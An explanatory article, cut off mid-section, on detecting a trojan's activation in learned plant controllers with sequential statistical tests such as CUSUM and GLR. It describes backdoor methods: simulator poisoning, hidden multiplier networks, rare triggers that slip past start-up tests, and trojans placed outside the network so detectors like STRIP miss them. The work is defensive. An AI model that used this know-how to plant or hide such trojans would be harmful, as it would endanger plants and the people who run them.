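# Detecting a trojan's activation in a running plant controller with sequential statistical tests

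## What is a trojan in a plant controller, and what can an operator see when it activates?

A trojan in a plant controller, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the software that runs an industrial process. The controller works normally until a particular condition, the trigger, appears in its inputs. It then sends harmful commands to the valves, pumps or heaters it controls. The moment when the trigger takes effect and the commands change is the trojan's activation, which operators have to detect from the running plant's data before the plant is damaged. Sequential tests are statistical methods for detecting a change in a stream of readings as the readings arrive. A familiar one is CUSUM, which adds up evidence of change until the sum crosses a threshold.

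A plant controller works in a loop. It takes in a measurement, such as a level or a temperature, computes a command, and sends the command to an actuator, such as a valve. The process responds, the measurement changes, and the loop repeats, often every second. In most plants the computation is a short formula. The most common controller, called a PID controller, combines the current gap between the measurement and its target (the set point), the accumulated past gap, and the gap's rate of change. An engineer can work out from the three coefficients what the controller will do. A learned controller replaces the formula with a policy produced by training. The policy is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how it will handle a new input.

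### Learned controllers already at work

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a learned controller at its Yokkaichi plant since 2022. The controller sets two valves on a column that distils butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from a mixture of substances with similar boiling points. Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the controller, reports in *"A world's first" is now routine* that the plant's conventional control could not hold the column's liquid level steady as the weather changed, so operators had been setting both valves by hand. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a reward. Operators first typed the controller's proposed commands into the control system, and it then took direct control for 35 days from January 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced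 that the plant had officially adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing, through swings of about 40°C in the outside temperature. The later account describes it as a routine part of operations.

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers jointly run the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), which sells the system, reported that initial results showed 10 to 15% less use of amine (the absorbing chemical) and steam, in an evaluation that was still under way in October 2025. The company has since moved the technique towards its standard product. According to Yokogawa's announcement of CENTUM R7.02 (2026, in Japanese), a version of its main plant control system that supports "AI control" goes on sale on 19 November 2026.

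### How a trojan gets in

These deployments also show that many people can handle a learned controller before it runs in a plant. A diagram in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade publication, shows the steps in Yokogawa's method. The customer sends two years of process history to a hosted service, which uses deep learning to build a simulator from the data and reinforcement learning to train a control model against that simulator. The finished model is then sent back to a computer on site. For one of its small controller modules, Yokogawa sells a yearly subscription to a cloud service in which customers do the training themselves, on a real machine or a simulator. These accounts give no sign of tampering, but they show that somebody could tamper with the simulator, with the model at the supplier after training, or with an update during delivery.

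Updates deserve particular attention because each new version gives an attacker another opportunity, and checking the old version doesn't show whether the new one contains a trojan. At Yokkaichi, a new version of the model went into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and the staff were still refining it when Yokogawa interviewed them. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown, so the two accounts may disagree about which version ran when.

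### Trojans that researchers have built

*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) studies a simulated two-wheeled robot that patrols a shop and returns to a charging station. Its controller is a neural network trained to imitate a classical steering rule. The network takes five numbers giving the robot's position, heading and destination, and outputs a speed for each wheel every 0.2 seconds. The trojan is a second network that runs beside the first and leaves it unchanged. It has about 4,600 weights, compared with about 100,000 in the first (counted from the layer sizes). It takes the same five inputs and outputs a single number, m, and the software multiplies both wheel speeds by m.

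In the training data, m was 1 almost everywhere, so multiplying by it changed nothing, but it took another value inside a 20 by 20 centimetre square around the charger. When that value was 0, the robot froze about 9 centimetres from the charging point, and when it was 10, the wheels suddenly raced in the same place. To measure how cleanly the trojan switched, Younesi and colleagues averaged the distance between m and 1 and divided it by the range of m in the training data, so that 0 means fully dormant and 1 fully active. The trojan that stopped the robot scored 0.901 inside the square and 0.011 outside it, and the one that made the wheels race scored 0.925 inside and 0.034 outside.

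That last figure, 0.034, is worse for the attacker than it looks. The racing trojan's multiplier ranged from 1 to 10, and 0.034 of that range is an average error of about 0.3. This would be a 30% error in wheel speed if it were spread evenly along the route, but most of it probably lies near the edge of the square, because m stayed close to 1 until the robot reached the end of its path. The trigger is also weak, because the robot goes to the charger regularly and a single trial run that ended there would have exposed the trojan. However, Younesi and colleagues describe stricter triggers, such as a certain heading combined with a certain destination, that ordinary driving would hardly ever produce.

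*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that corrupts the simulator in which someone else trains the controller, without touching the finished controller. In about one step out of a hundred, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns. If the policy responds with the attacker's target command, training continues normally. If it responds with anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for the next few steps, and the policy loses reward. The attacker does not need to see or change the reward. Reinforcement learning finds the best strategy in the altered simulator, which is to issue the target command whenever the trigger appears and to do the task well the rest of the time.

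On three standard simulated control tasks, the resulting policies gave the target command (to within a set tolerance) in 92.4%, 94.1% and 98.5% of triggered states. Without the trigger, they scored about 6% below a clean policy on one task and no worse on the other two. The trigger in these tests was an artificial flag appended to the input, which is easier to learn than a pattern in real readings. The team also built two robot tasks with depth-camera images as input, and the success rates in simulation were 92.3% and 93.2%. When the team moved these policies onto physical robots, one robot accelerated into another at a crossing, and a robot carrying a ball to a table swerved and dropped it. The physical evidence for the crossing includes recorded speeds from one run with the trigger and one without.

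*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure of activation on hardware. The trigger was a small printed patch on the floor, in front of a wheeled robot that steers by camera and laser scanner. The trojaned policy carried out the attacker's manoeuvre in 83.5% of trials with the patch. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. Three older attack methods succeeded in only 21.3% to 57.0% of trials on the same robot. Huang and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the laser readings, which the attacker cannot control and which differ from run to run. An attacker who could influence only some of a plant's measurements would face the same difficulty, unless the trigger was a state that the plant reaches by itself.

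None of these machines is a plant. A robot can crash within a second or two of a bad command, while a tank or a column may take minutes to drift to a dangerous state, which leaves more time to react but also makes the signal slower. Younesi and colleagues' review of earlier work covers industrial control systems, but the backdoor in that case was in the attack detector. Walita and colleagues poisoned the detector's training data so that it overlooked anomalies in the process. Younesi and colleagues leave catching a trojaned controller during operation to future work. Other researchers have tested detectors on trojaned policies, mostly in games. A literature search in 2026 found no published experiment in which anyone ran a sequential test on a trojaned plant controller and compared the delay before the alarm with the time to damage.

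Laboratory work cannot settle whether an attacker has ever activated a trojan in a working plant. A lack of reports would be weak evidence that it has never happened, because an activation may go unrecognised. Younesi and colleagues chose the charging station partly because a robot that stops or lurches there looks like an ordinary fault, and they expect that people would recognise the racing trojan, if at all, only after the collision.

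### Why checks before start-up are not enough

Plant engineers test learned controllers before they trust them. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes how Yokogawa's engineers exposed the Fadhili controllers to a wide range of disturbances in a simulator, then introduced them one subsection at a time. They kept the plant's existing interlocks, the automatic cut-outs that act when a process reaches a limit. Such tests are good at showing whether a controller copes with ordinary disturbances, but they can miss a trojan because the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary disturbances don't produce.

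Suppose a trigger requires five measurements to each lie in a particular twentieth of their range at the same time. If the readings were independent and evenly spread, this would happen in one second out of 3.2 million, or about once in 37 days, which is longer than the first trial at Yokkaichi. Real readings move together and cluster around their set points, so the true wait could be a few hours or many years. An attacker who knows the plant can choose a combination that rarely occurs.

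If the trojan came from the simulator, tests in that simulator may also miss it, because whoever altered the simulator controls when the trigger appears and can keep it out of the test runs. Rathbun and colleagues point out that existing defences for trojaned policies need clean data as a baseline for normal behaviour, and that a victim who trained in a poisoned simulator has none. They add that the simulator's interference resembles domain randomisation, in which engineers deliberately vary a simulated world to make a policy more robust, so even someone who inspects the training data may not notice it. For now, they recommend simulators whose code the buyer can read, though they do not consider this infallible. Careful buying and testing make a trojan less likely, but there is still reason to monitor the controller once it is running.

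### The three streams

An operator can record data at three points in the loop: the controller's input, its command and the plant's response. The input consists of the sensor readings, the set points and anything else the policy takes in. The response is what the process measurably does after the command.

The input stream contains the trigger, but the operator does not know which combination of values to look for, and a good trigger looks like a rare but plausible state of the plant. A trojan's activation is by definition the moment when it changes the controller's commands, so its activation must appear in the commands. In the robot of Younesi and colleagues, the main network's output stays normal and the harm enters at the multiplication that follows. A log of that output would have shown nothing, so the operator has to record the signal that reaches the actuator. Even in that record,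 an odd command is weak evidence of a trojan. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that their controller, which nobody suspects of having a trojan, sometimes moves the valves in ways that a human would never think of, and during the 35-day trial operators phoned several times to ask whether they could switch it off.

The plant response comes later than the command because the process takes time to react. But it shows the physical effect, and it does not depend on a judgment about which commands are sensible. The trojans described above also don't tamper with the sensors, so the response is more trustworthy here than in attacks where an intruder falsifies the readings, at least as long as the attacker has compromised nothing else in the plant.

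### A tank to work with

An example tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, holds liquid to a depth of 0.8 metres, and overflows at 1.2 metres. Downstream users decide how fast liquid leaves. Every second, a learned controller reads the level and the outflow and sets the inlet valve's opening, as a percentage, so that inflow matches outflow and the level stays at 0.8 metres.

Excess opening is any opening beyond what the current outflow requires. Each percentage point of it adds 0.0005 cubic metres of liquid a second. Spread over 2 square metres, that liquid raises the level by 0.25 millimetres a second. An excess of e percentage points therefore raises the level by 0.25 × e millimetres a second for as long as it lasts.

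In this tank, the input stream consists of the level and the outflow, the command stream is the valve opening, and the response is the level over the seconds that follow. The level is therefore both a result of past commands and an input to the next. When users draw more liquid, a controller without a trojan opens the valve further, so a record of the valve alone may look much as it would if a trojan had opened it. If a trojan adds 10 points of excess opening, the command changes within one second, but the level rises by only 2.5 millimetres in that time. At that rate, the level takes 160 seconds to rise the remaining 400 millimetres before the tank overflows.

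## How does a sequential test turn a stream of readings into an alarm?

Suppose the operator of the example tank records the valve's excess opening every second, counting a shortfall as negative. This number is a residual, the difference between an observed value and the value that a reference model predicts. A controller without a trojan constantly makes small corrections, so the residual scatters around zero. Suppose the scatter follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each reading is independent of the one before. (Readings from a real plant are correlated, which causes extra false alarms.) Residuals are easier to handle in units of their standard deviation, σ, so 1σ here means 2 points of excess opening.

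### Why a fixed threshold misses small shifts

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single reading crosses a fixed limit. Manufacturers call this a Shewhart chart and use it widely in quality control. If the operator accepts one false alarm a day, a normal reading can cross the limit only once in 86,400 times, which puts the limit at 4.23σ, or about 8.5 points of excess opening.

If a trojan adds 10 points (5σ), each reading has a 78% chance of crossing the limit, and the alarm sounds within a second or two. If it adds only 2 points, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,600 and the alarm takes 27 minutes on average, twice as long as the tank takes to overflow. If it adds 0.2 points, the alarm sounds about every 15 hours instead of every 24, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance.

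*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) attributes this weakness to the chart ignoring all past readings. A single reading of 1σ is unremarkable, but a minute of readings that average 1σ is very unlikely in normal operation, and a limit on single readings ignores that average. For large, sudden changes, few methods do better than the chart. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, at a given rate of false alarms, it has the highest probability of raising the alarm at the reading where the change occurs.

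### The log-likelihood ratio

To use past readings, a test must measure how much evidence each one provides. It can do this with the log-likelihood ratio, ln(f1(x)/f0(x)), where f0(x) is the probability density of a reading x in normal operation and f1(x) is its density after activation. The ratio is positive when the reading is more probable after activation than before, and negative when it is less probable. If x is a normally distributed residual, measured in units of its standard deviation σ, and activation moves its mean from 0 to μ without changing σ, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to μx − μ²/2.

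For a shift of 1σ, the log-likelihood ratio of a reading of xσ is x − 0.5. A reading of 1.8σ, for example, has a density of 0.290 after the change and 0.079 before it, so it is 3.7 times as probable after the change and its log-likelihood ratio is 1.3. A reading of 0.5σ is halfway between the two averages, so it provides no evidence either way.

Among tests on the same reading with the same false alarm rate, a test that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold has the lowest miss rate, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Taking the logarithm makes the evidence easy to accumulate, because the probabilities of independent readings multiply and their log-likelihood ratios therefore add.

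The log-likelihood ratio is negative on average in normal operation and positive on average after the trojan activates. Its average after activation is the information per reading, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a shift of μ standard deviations in the mean of a normal distribution, this is μ²/2. A shift of 1σ gives 0.5 nats per reading (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), and a shift of 0.1σ gives 0.005. Because the shift is squared, a trojan that shifts the readings a tenth as much provides a hundredth of the evidence per reading.

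### From Wald's test to CUSUM

Abraham Wald published the first sequential test built on this ratio, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios as the readings arrive and stops when the sum crosses an upper or lower limit. The tester concludes that the readings come from f1 if the sum crosses the upper limit, and from f0 if it crosses the lower one. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that if the readings are independent and all come from the same distribution, no test with the same error probabilities, sequential or not, needs fewer readings on average (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). To distinguish a 1σ shift from normal operation with a 0.1% chance of error either way, Wald's test needs about 15 readings on average, while a test with a fixed number of readings needs 39.

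However, Wald's test assumes that all the readings come from f0 or all from f1, while a trojan stays dormant for months and then activates, switching the readings from f0 to f1. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, a paper on detecting malicious sensors in control systems, point out that an adversary may be a "sleeper agent", so a monitor can never permanently conclude that the system is normal. Wald's test would declare the tank's controller normal about 15 seconds after start-up and then stop.

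Ignoring the lower edge and continuing the sum delays the alarm. In normal operation the sum falls by 0.5 per reading on average, so after an hour it is near −1,800. If the trojan then activates, the sum takes another hour of shifted readings to return to zero.

The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem with the cumulative sum test, CUSUM. It follows the same sum but never lets it fall below zero:

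S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of reading t)

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. The example below applies CUSUM to ten residuals from the tank. A 1σ shift starts at the fifth second, and the threshold is only 4 to keep the example short.

| Second | Residual (σ) | Log-likelihood ratio | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
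| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 (activation) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 (alarm) |

No reading exceeds 1.9σ, so a limit of 4.23σ on single readings would not have raised an alarm. In second 3, a normal reading of 1.1σ raises S to 0.6, and the next reading brings it back to zero. After activation, S falls once but keeps most of its increase, and the alarm sounds on the sixth shifted reading.

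Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that S always equals the largest total possible from starting the sum at any earlier reading. In effect, CUSUM compares every possible activation time at once and selects the most likely one. An investigator can therefore estimate when the trojan activated by finding the first reading after S was last at zero. In the example, this correctly gives second 5.

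### How often it sounds by mistake

The threshold h sets the rate of false alarms, which engineers usually express as the mean time between false alarms, or how long the detector runs on average in normal operation before it raises an alarm by chance. If the operator wants a mean time of at least G readings, a threshold of h = ln(G) achieves it, as long as the readings are independent and their distribution during normal operation is known. At one reading a second, this formula gives a threshold of 11.4 for one false alarm a day and 17.3 for one a year.

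The proof adapts an argument that Veeravalli and Banerjee use for the Shiryaev-Roberts test, a close relative of CUSUM. Each reading so far has a likelihood ratio (without the logarithm) for all the readings from that one to the present, and R is the sum of these ratios. In normal operation a likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so each new reading adds a term that averages 1 and leaves the average of the older terms unchanged. R therefore grows by 1 per reading on average, and when the alarm sounds, the average number of readings that have passed equals the average value of R. CUSUM sounds the alarm when the largest term in R reaches e^h. R is then at least e^h, so the average wait is also at least e^h.

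The guarantee against false alarms relies on f0 being the true distribution of the normal readings. The distribution f1 doesn't have to be the true one after activation, because the ratio f1/f0 averages 1 in normal operation for any f1. A bad guess for f1 may delay a true alarm but doesn't weaken the guarantee against false ones.

### How long it takes to sound

After activation, S rises on average by the information per sample, so the detection delay is approximately the threshold, ln(G), divided by the information per sample. The table gives this delay for a CUSUM tuned to the actual size of the shift, at one reading a second, next to the delay of a fixed limit on single readings.

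| Lasting shift | Information per reading (nats) | Fixed limit, one false alarm a day | CUSUM, one false alarm a day | CUSUM, one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2 | 78 s | 6 s | 9 s |
| 1σ | 0.5 | 27 min | 23 s | 35 s |
| 0.5σ | 0.125 | 2.9 h | 91 s | 138 s |
| 0.1σ | 0.005 | 15 h | 38 min | 58 min |

Cutting false alarms from one a day to one a year lengthens the detection delay by only half, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. The size of the shift matters far more, since halving it quadruples the delay.

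The CUSUM figures overstate the threshold and delay needed, particularly for small shifts. A more precise calculation treats the sum as a continuous random walk with a floor at zero. For a 1σ shift, this lowers the threshold for one false alarm a day from 11.4 to about 9.5 and the delay from 23 to 19 seconds. For a 0.1σ shift, a threshold of about 6 is enough, and the delay falls from 38 to 17 minutes. An operator with a long record of normal readings can find such a threshold by running the test on that record.

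Detection delays also vary widely between activations. Xie and colleagues plot an example in which the average moves from 0 to 0.1σ at reading 500, a change too small to see in the readings. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 readings later. The formula predicts an average delay of 400 readings for that threshold and the finer calculation about 250, so this was a lucky run. With a threshold of 1, the same run produces a false alarm at reading 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a run with a shift of the same size, in which a test that also uses a probability distribution for the time of the change takes about 500 readings to detect the shift.

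### In what sense CUSUM is the best test

Page found CUSUM by intuition, and others later proved that it is optimal. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging a test by its average delay in the worst case, over all possible moments of change and all possible earlier readings. He proved that, among tests with the same mean time between false alarms, none has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM to first order as that mean time grows towards infinity. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recounts that Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's criterion for any mean time between false alarms. Lai later derived a lower bound on the delay under a less strict criterion, which assumes typical earlier readings, and CUSUM also reaches that bound to first order.

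Lorden's worst case suits a trojan well, though it may look too pessimistic for ordinary faults, which aren't timed to evade detection. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result by Moustakides that a defender faces Lorden's delay when an adversary watches the readings and times the change accordingly. An attacker could arrange something close to this because a trojan's trigger depends on the controller's inputs. CUSUM takes longest to detect a change that begins when S is zero, but S is at or near zero most of the time in normal operation. For a 1σ shift, perfect timing therefore adds only about a second to the delay.

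The optimality results of Lorden and Moustakides assume that the readings are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change is permanent. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* argues that the usual criteria may be the wrong ones if the change is temporary and late detection is of little use. In the tank, a 1σ shift lasting 10 seconds adds about 5 to S, less than half of the 11.4 needed for an alarm, and S then falls back toward zero.

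### The unknown attacker

The most serious objection to Wald's test and CUSUM is that both require f1, the distribution of the readings after the change. Satchidanandan and Kumar argue that nobody can specify this distribution for a control system under attack, or even a family of distributions with a few unknown parameters. Without f1, neither test can compute its likelihood ratio. They propose testing only whether the readings still fit normal operation. Their test computes how much the readings in a recent window vary, individually and together, and raises an alarm if the result would be too improbable in normal operation. In a simulation of a small process plant, a sensor began reporting false values at step 4,500, and the test statistic then climbed steadily.

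The operator cannot compute the true likelihood ratio of an unknown trojan, but a CUSUM with a guessed post-activation distribution f1 still works to a degree. Suppose the operator tunes it to a 1σ shift in the residual and sets the threshold to 11.4. If the trojan shifts the residual by 2σ, the alarm takes about 8 seconds, 2 seconds longer than with perfect tuning. For 0.6σ it takes about 80 seconds. Below 0.5σ, half the assumed shift, the sum no longer rises on average and reaches the threshold only through chance fluctuations. This takes about 7 minutes for 0.4σ and about 20 hours for 0.1σ, compared with less than 40 minutes for a CUSUM correctly tuned to 0.1σ. Detecting a downward shift requires a second CUSUM with the sign reversed. Both tests are unreliable if the trojan makes the valve swing more widely around the same average, because they are designed to detect a change in the average.

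#### Estimating the change from the data

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which Lorden also proposed, removes the need to guess the size of the shift. For each possible activation time, it finds the shift size that makes the readings since then most probable and uses it in the likelihood ratio. For a shift in the mean of normally distributed readings, the result for m readings is the square of their total, divided by 2m. On the ten residuals above, the largest value is 4.4, for an activation at second 5 and an estimated shift of 1.2σ. CUSUM, which was given the true size of 1σ, reached 4.3.

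The GLR value is never smaller than the CUSUM value, because it always uses the shift size that fits best. This holds in normal operation too, so the GLR test needs a somewhat higher threshold to keep the same false alarm rate. Veeravalli and Banerjee give Lorden's result that the higher threshold adds little delay when false alarms are rare. For a family of distributions with one unknown parameter, the first-order delay of the GLR test is ln(G) divided by the information per sample, whatever the parameter's true value. Lorden's result excludes shifts smaller than 1/ln(G), which is about 0.09σ at one false alarm a day.

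The GLR test takes more computation than CUSUM. CUSUM needs only its last value and the new reading, whereas the GLR test generally has to go back over every possible activation time. After a day of one reading per second, it has 86,400 candidate times to check every second. Window-limited versions, for which Lai gave a general theory in 1998, consider only activation times within the last m readings. Lai made the window length depend on the permitted rate of false alarms, and with a well-chosen length the test performs as well as the full version to first order. A window that is too short can miss a small shift. For example, 600 readings collect only 3 nats on average from a 0.1σ shift, so the test would reach a threshold of 11.4 only by chance, however long the shift lasted.

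*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proposes a variant that needs less computation. It estimates the size of the shift from a sliding window, then runs an ordinary CUSUM with that estimate. It is also optimal to first order, and its window can be much shorter than the GLR test requires. But it assumes that the possible distributions after the change lie at least a known distance from the distribution under normal operation, which excludes a trojan that makes arbitrarily small changes.

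*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes another of Lai's methods, which averages the likelihood ratio over many possible sizes with fixed weights instead of picking the best-fitting size. Unlike the GLR statistic, this average has a mean of 1 in normal operation, so the proof above still holds and h = ln(G) keeps its guarantee.

*Change, dependence, and discovery* also notes that the distribution before a change is often known, while the one after it rarely is. This is reasonably true of a plant, since every hour a trojan stays dormant adds to the record of normal readings. But tests that estimate the change still need a family of possible changes, and Satchidanandan and Kumar deny that anyone can supply one. For example, a test for shifts in the average can estimate the size of a shift, but that does not make it a test for swings or altered timing.

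#### Testing only for normality

Nonparametric tests don't assume that the readings follow a particular family of distributions. Xie and colleagues describe one that keeps a stock of normal readings and compares the most recent block of B readings with blocks drawn from the stock. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when readings resemble others in their own block more than those in the other block. With a suitable measure of resemblance, the discrepancy responds to any difference between two distributions. Xie and colleagues also give a formula for the mean time between false alarms, and thresholds calculated from it agreed well with simulations.

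Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a similar approach to detect an attacker who replaces a plant's measurements. They compare the distribution of the received measurements with the one the plant normally produces, without modelling the attacker. In the long run, this can detect any attack that persistently changes the measurements' statistics. A temporary attack does not change an infinitely long average, however, so by their definition every such attack is stealthy. In practice they use a sliding window, and confidence in the detection depends on the lengths of the window and the attack.

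These tests fully answer the objection because they need only normal data. They are slower, though, because they aren't designed for a particular change and their block length must be fixed in advance. The average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.1σ, so a lasting shift of 0.1σ moves it by only one standard error, which often happens by chance. With a block of 2,000 readings, the same shift is 4.5 standard errors, but the block takes more than half an hour to fill.

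#### A robust CUSUM

In *OT-DETECT*, Das and Ganguly (2026) try to keep the speed of CUSUM without knowing the exact distributions. They start from two samples of residuals, one from normal operation and one from operation under attack. For each sample, they form the set of all distributions within a small Wasserstein distance of it, which is the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. An optimisation then finds the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. After some smoothing, the logarithm of their ratio replaces the log-likelihood ratio in an ordinary CUSUM.

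Das and Ganguly tested the method on a simulated process with four connected tanks, in which an attacker falsified the sensor readings. It detected weak attacks with normally distributed noise about as quickly as an earlier CUSUM designed for that case. When the attacker's noise was stronger or not normally distributed, it detected the attack sooner than the earlier CUSUM.

Das and Ganguly describe the method as free of assumptions about the attacker's model or strategy, but its need for a sample from the attacked system weakens that claim. Their experiments used 150 normal residuals and 100 from the attacked system. They suggest that such data could come from past operation, controlled experiments or tests on real hardware, and they acknowledge that the dependence on attacked data limits the method for now. An operator who suspects a trojan but doesn't know its trigger can't make the controller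 misbehave, and so can't collect an attacked sample. The operator could invent an attack instead, but that means guessing f1 again. The safety margin around the guess is also narrow. The sets in the main experiments reached at most 0.01 from each sample, while the normal and attacked samples were between 0.43 and 1.80 apart. Larger sets give more protection, but the method fails once they overlap.

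The guarantee against false alarms is also weaker than the one for a standard CUSUM. Das and Ganguly prove that the probability of a false alarm within the first T readings is at most 2·exp(−h²/8V), where V is the sum over those readings of a bound on the variance of each score. V grows with every reading, so for any fixed threshold the bound loosens as the detector runs. If each reading adds 1 to V, as it does for the 1σ shift, keeping the probability of a false alarm below 5% for an hour requires a threshold of 326. After about five hours at that threshold, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. At 0.5 nats per reading, S would also take almost 11 minutes to reach 326, compared with 23 seconds for a standard CUSUM to reach a threshold of 11.4.

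The bound is loose because it ignores the downward drift of the sum in normal operation, and Das and Ganguly state that it holds only for a limited period. They chose the thresholds for their experiments by simulation. With a threshold of 10, the average delay was 46 steps for a weak attack and 2 for a strong one. The attack began at 250 seconds, and the detector had already raised a false alarm by then in 6% of the 150 runs for the weak attack and 10% for the strong one. At a steady rate this would be one or more false alarms an hour. With a threshold of 50 there were no false alarms, and the delays rose to 279 and 8 steps. However, 150 runs of 250 seconds amount to only about ten hours of normal operation, which is too little to establish a rate of one false alarm a day.

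## What do the controller's commands reveal when a trojan activates?

A sequential test on the commands requires the probability of each command in normal operation. The meaning of that probability depends on how the controller picks its commands.

A stochastic policy draws its commands at random. For a valve, the network usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the software samples an opening from it. At a certain level and outflow, the controller of the example tank might output a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A controller with discrete choices, such as a pump that can be off, slow or fast, outputs a probability for each option, and the software either samples one or takes the most probable. In both cases an engineer can read the distribution of commands for a given state directly from the network's output.

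A deterministic policy always outputs the same command for a given state. An operator with a clean copy of the network could therefore prove tampering from a single difference between the two outputs, without a statistical test. An operator who has no clean copy compares each command with a reference model's prediction, and the residual scatters because the model is imperfect. The normal distribution f0 then describes the model's errors. The 2-point scatter in the tank arises because the reference there (the opening that matches the outflow) leaves out the controller's small corrections.

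### Why the network's own probabilities are no reference

The network in a stochastic or discrete controller outputs a probability for every command, but a monitor that raises an alarm on low-probability commands will miss a trojan. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a trojaned policy as one whose distribution matches a clean policy's when the trigger is absent and the attacker's target behaviour when the trigger is present. The network therefore assigns a high probability to the malicious command when the trigger is present.

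Suppose the trojan moves the tank controller's mean output from 40% to 50%, with the standard deviation unchanged at 2 points, and the valve opens to 50%. That is the most probable opening under the network's own distribution, but it lies 5σ from the mean of a reference that still predicts 40%, where its density is about 270,000 times lower. The log-likelihood ratio is 12.5, so a CUSUM with a threshold of 11.4 raises the alarm on one reading.

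The network's probabilities can still contain traces of a trojan. STRIP, a detector developed for image classifiers, perturbs an input many times and measures how uncertain the network's output becomes. A strong trigger keeps the output unusually certain. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested STRIP on trojaned policies for three Atari games. It reached an AUC of 0.900, the best result of any method in that test. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

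Guo and Huang then planted the same trojans a different way, leaving the trained policy unchanged and adding an if-statement that hands control to a separate malicious policy when the trigger appears. STRIP's AUC fell to 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, because the network it probed no longer contained the trojan. Younesi and colleagues' second network, which multiplies the robot's wheel speeds, has the same structure. Guo and Huang's method, which uses only states and commands, kept an AUC of 0.868 on these games.

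### Commands alone, or commands given the plant's state

The reference can describe the marginal distribution of commands, which is how often each one occurs over a long period whatever the plant is doing, or the conditional distribution, which is how often each one occurs when the plant is in a particular state.

Suppose that changing demand makes the tank's valve opening vary around an average of 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trojan that opens the valve to 50% when the outflow requires 40% moves the command by only 1σ of the marginal distribution, so a reading provides 0.5 nats of evidence. The conditional distribution has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the same reading provides 12.5 nats, 25 times as much. Even the marginal figure of 0.5 nats overstates the evidence, because demand stays high for hours at a time and can produce the same long run of large openings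 as a trojan.

In a closed loop, a conditional reference has the further advantage that the residual grows as the trojan raises the level. A controller without a trojan would start to close the valve, so a reference that takes the level into account predicts a lower command while the malicious command stays where it is.

Such a reference can be hard to get. For the tank, a mass balance is enough. For a distillation column, the operator could fit a model to logs of the suspect controller's behaviour from a period when the trigger was absent. This needs no clean controller, and the model reproduces the strange but legitimate valve movements that worried the operators at Yokkaichi. But the trigger is a rare combination of readings, so the logs contain few examples near it, and the model's predictions are least reliable there. The operator also cannot guarantee that the trigger was absent during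 that period.

Alternatively, the operator could have a different supplier train a second controller on a different simulator. Two trojan-free controllers will often give different commands, because a plant can usually be run well in more than one way. If their commands typically differ by 6 points instead of 2, a 10-point trojan amounts to 1.7σ and provides 1.4 nats per reading instead of 12.5. The test would still reach a threshold of 11.4 in about 8 seconds, but a 2-point trojan would take more than 3 minutes to detect.

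### BehaviorGuard

The system that Yu and colleagues built works on policies with discrete choices. It compares the network's probabilities with statistics from clean runs. At each step t, it computes a drift score:

D(t) = ½ × Σ ((p_k(t) − μ_k) / σ_k)²

Here p_k(t) is the probability that the network gives to option k at that step, μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that probability over the clean runs, and the sum covers all the options. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to σ_k to avoid division by zero.)

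For example, a pump might have three speeds, with average probabilities in clean operation of 0.2 for off, 0.7 for slow and 0.1 for fast, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. An ordinary step with probabilities of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10 has a drift score of 0.25. If a trojan moves the probabilities to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the score is 114.

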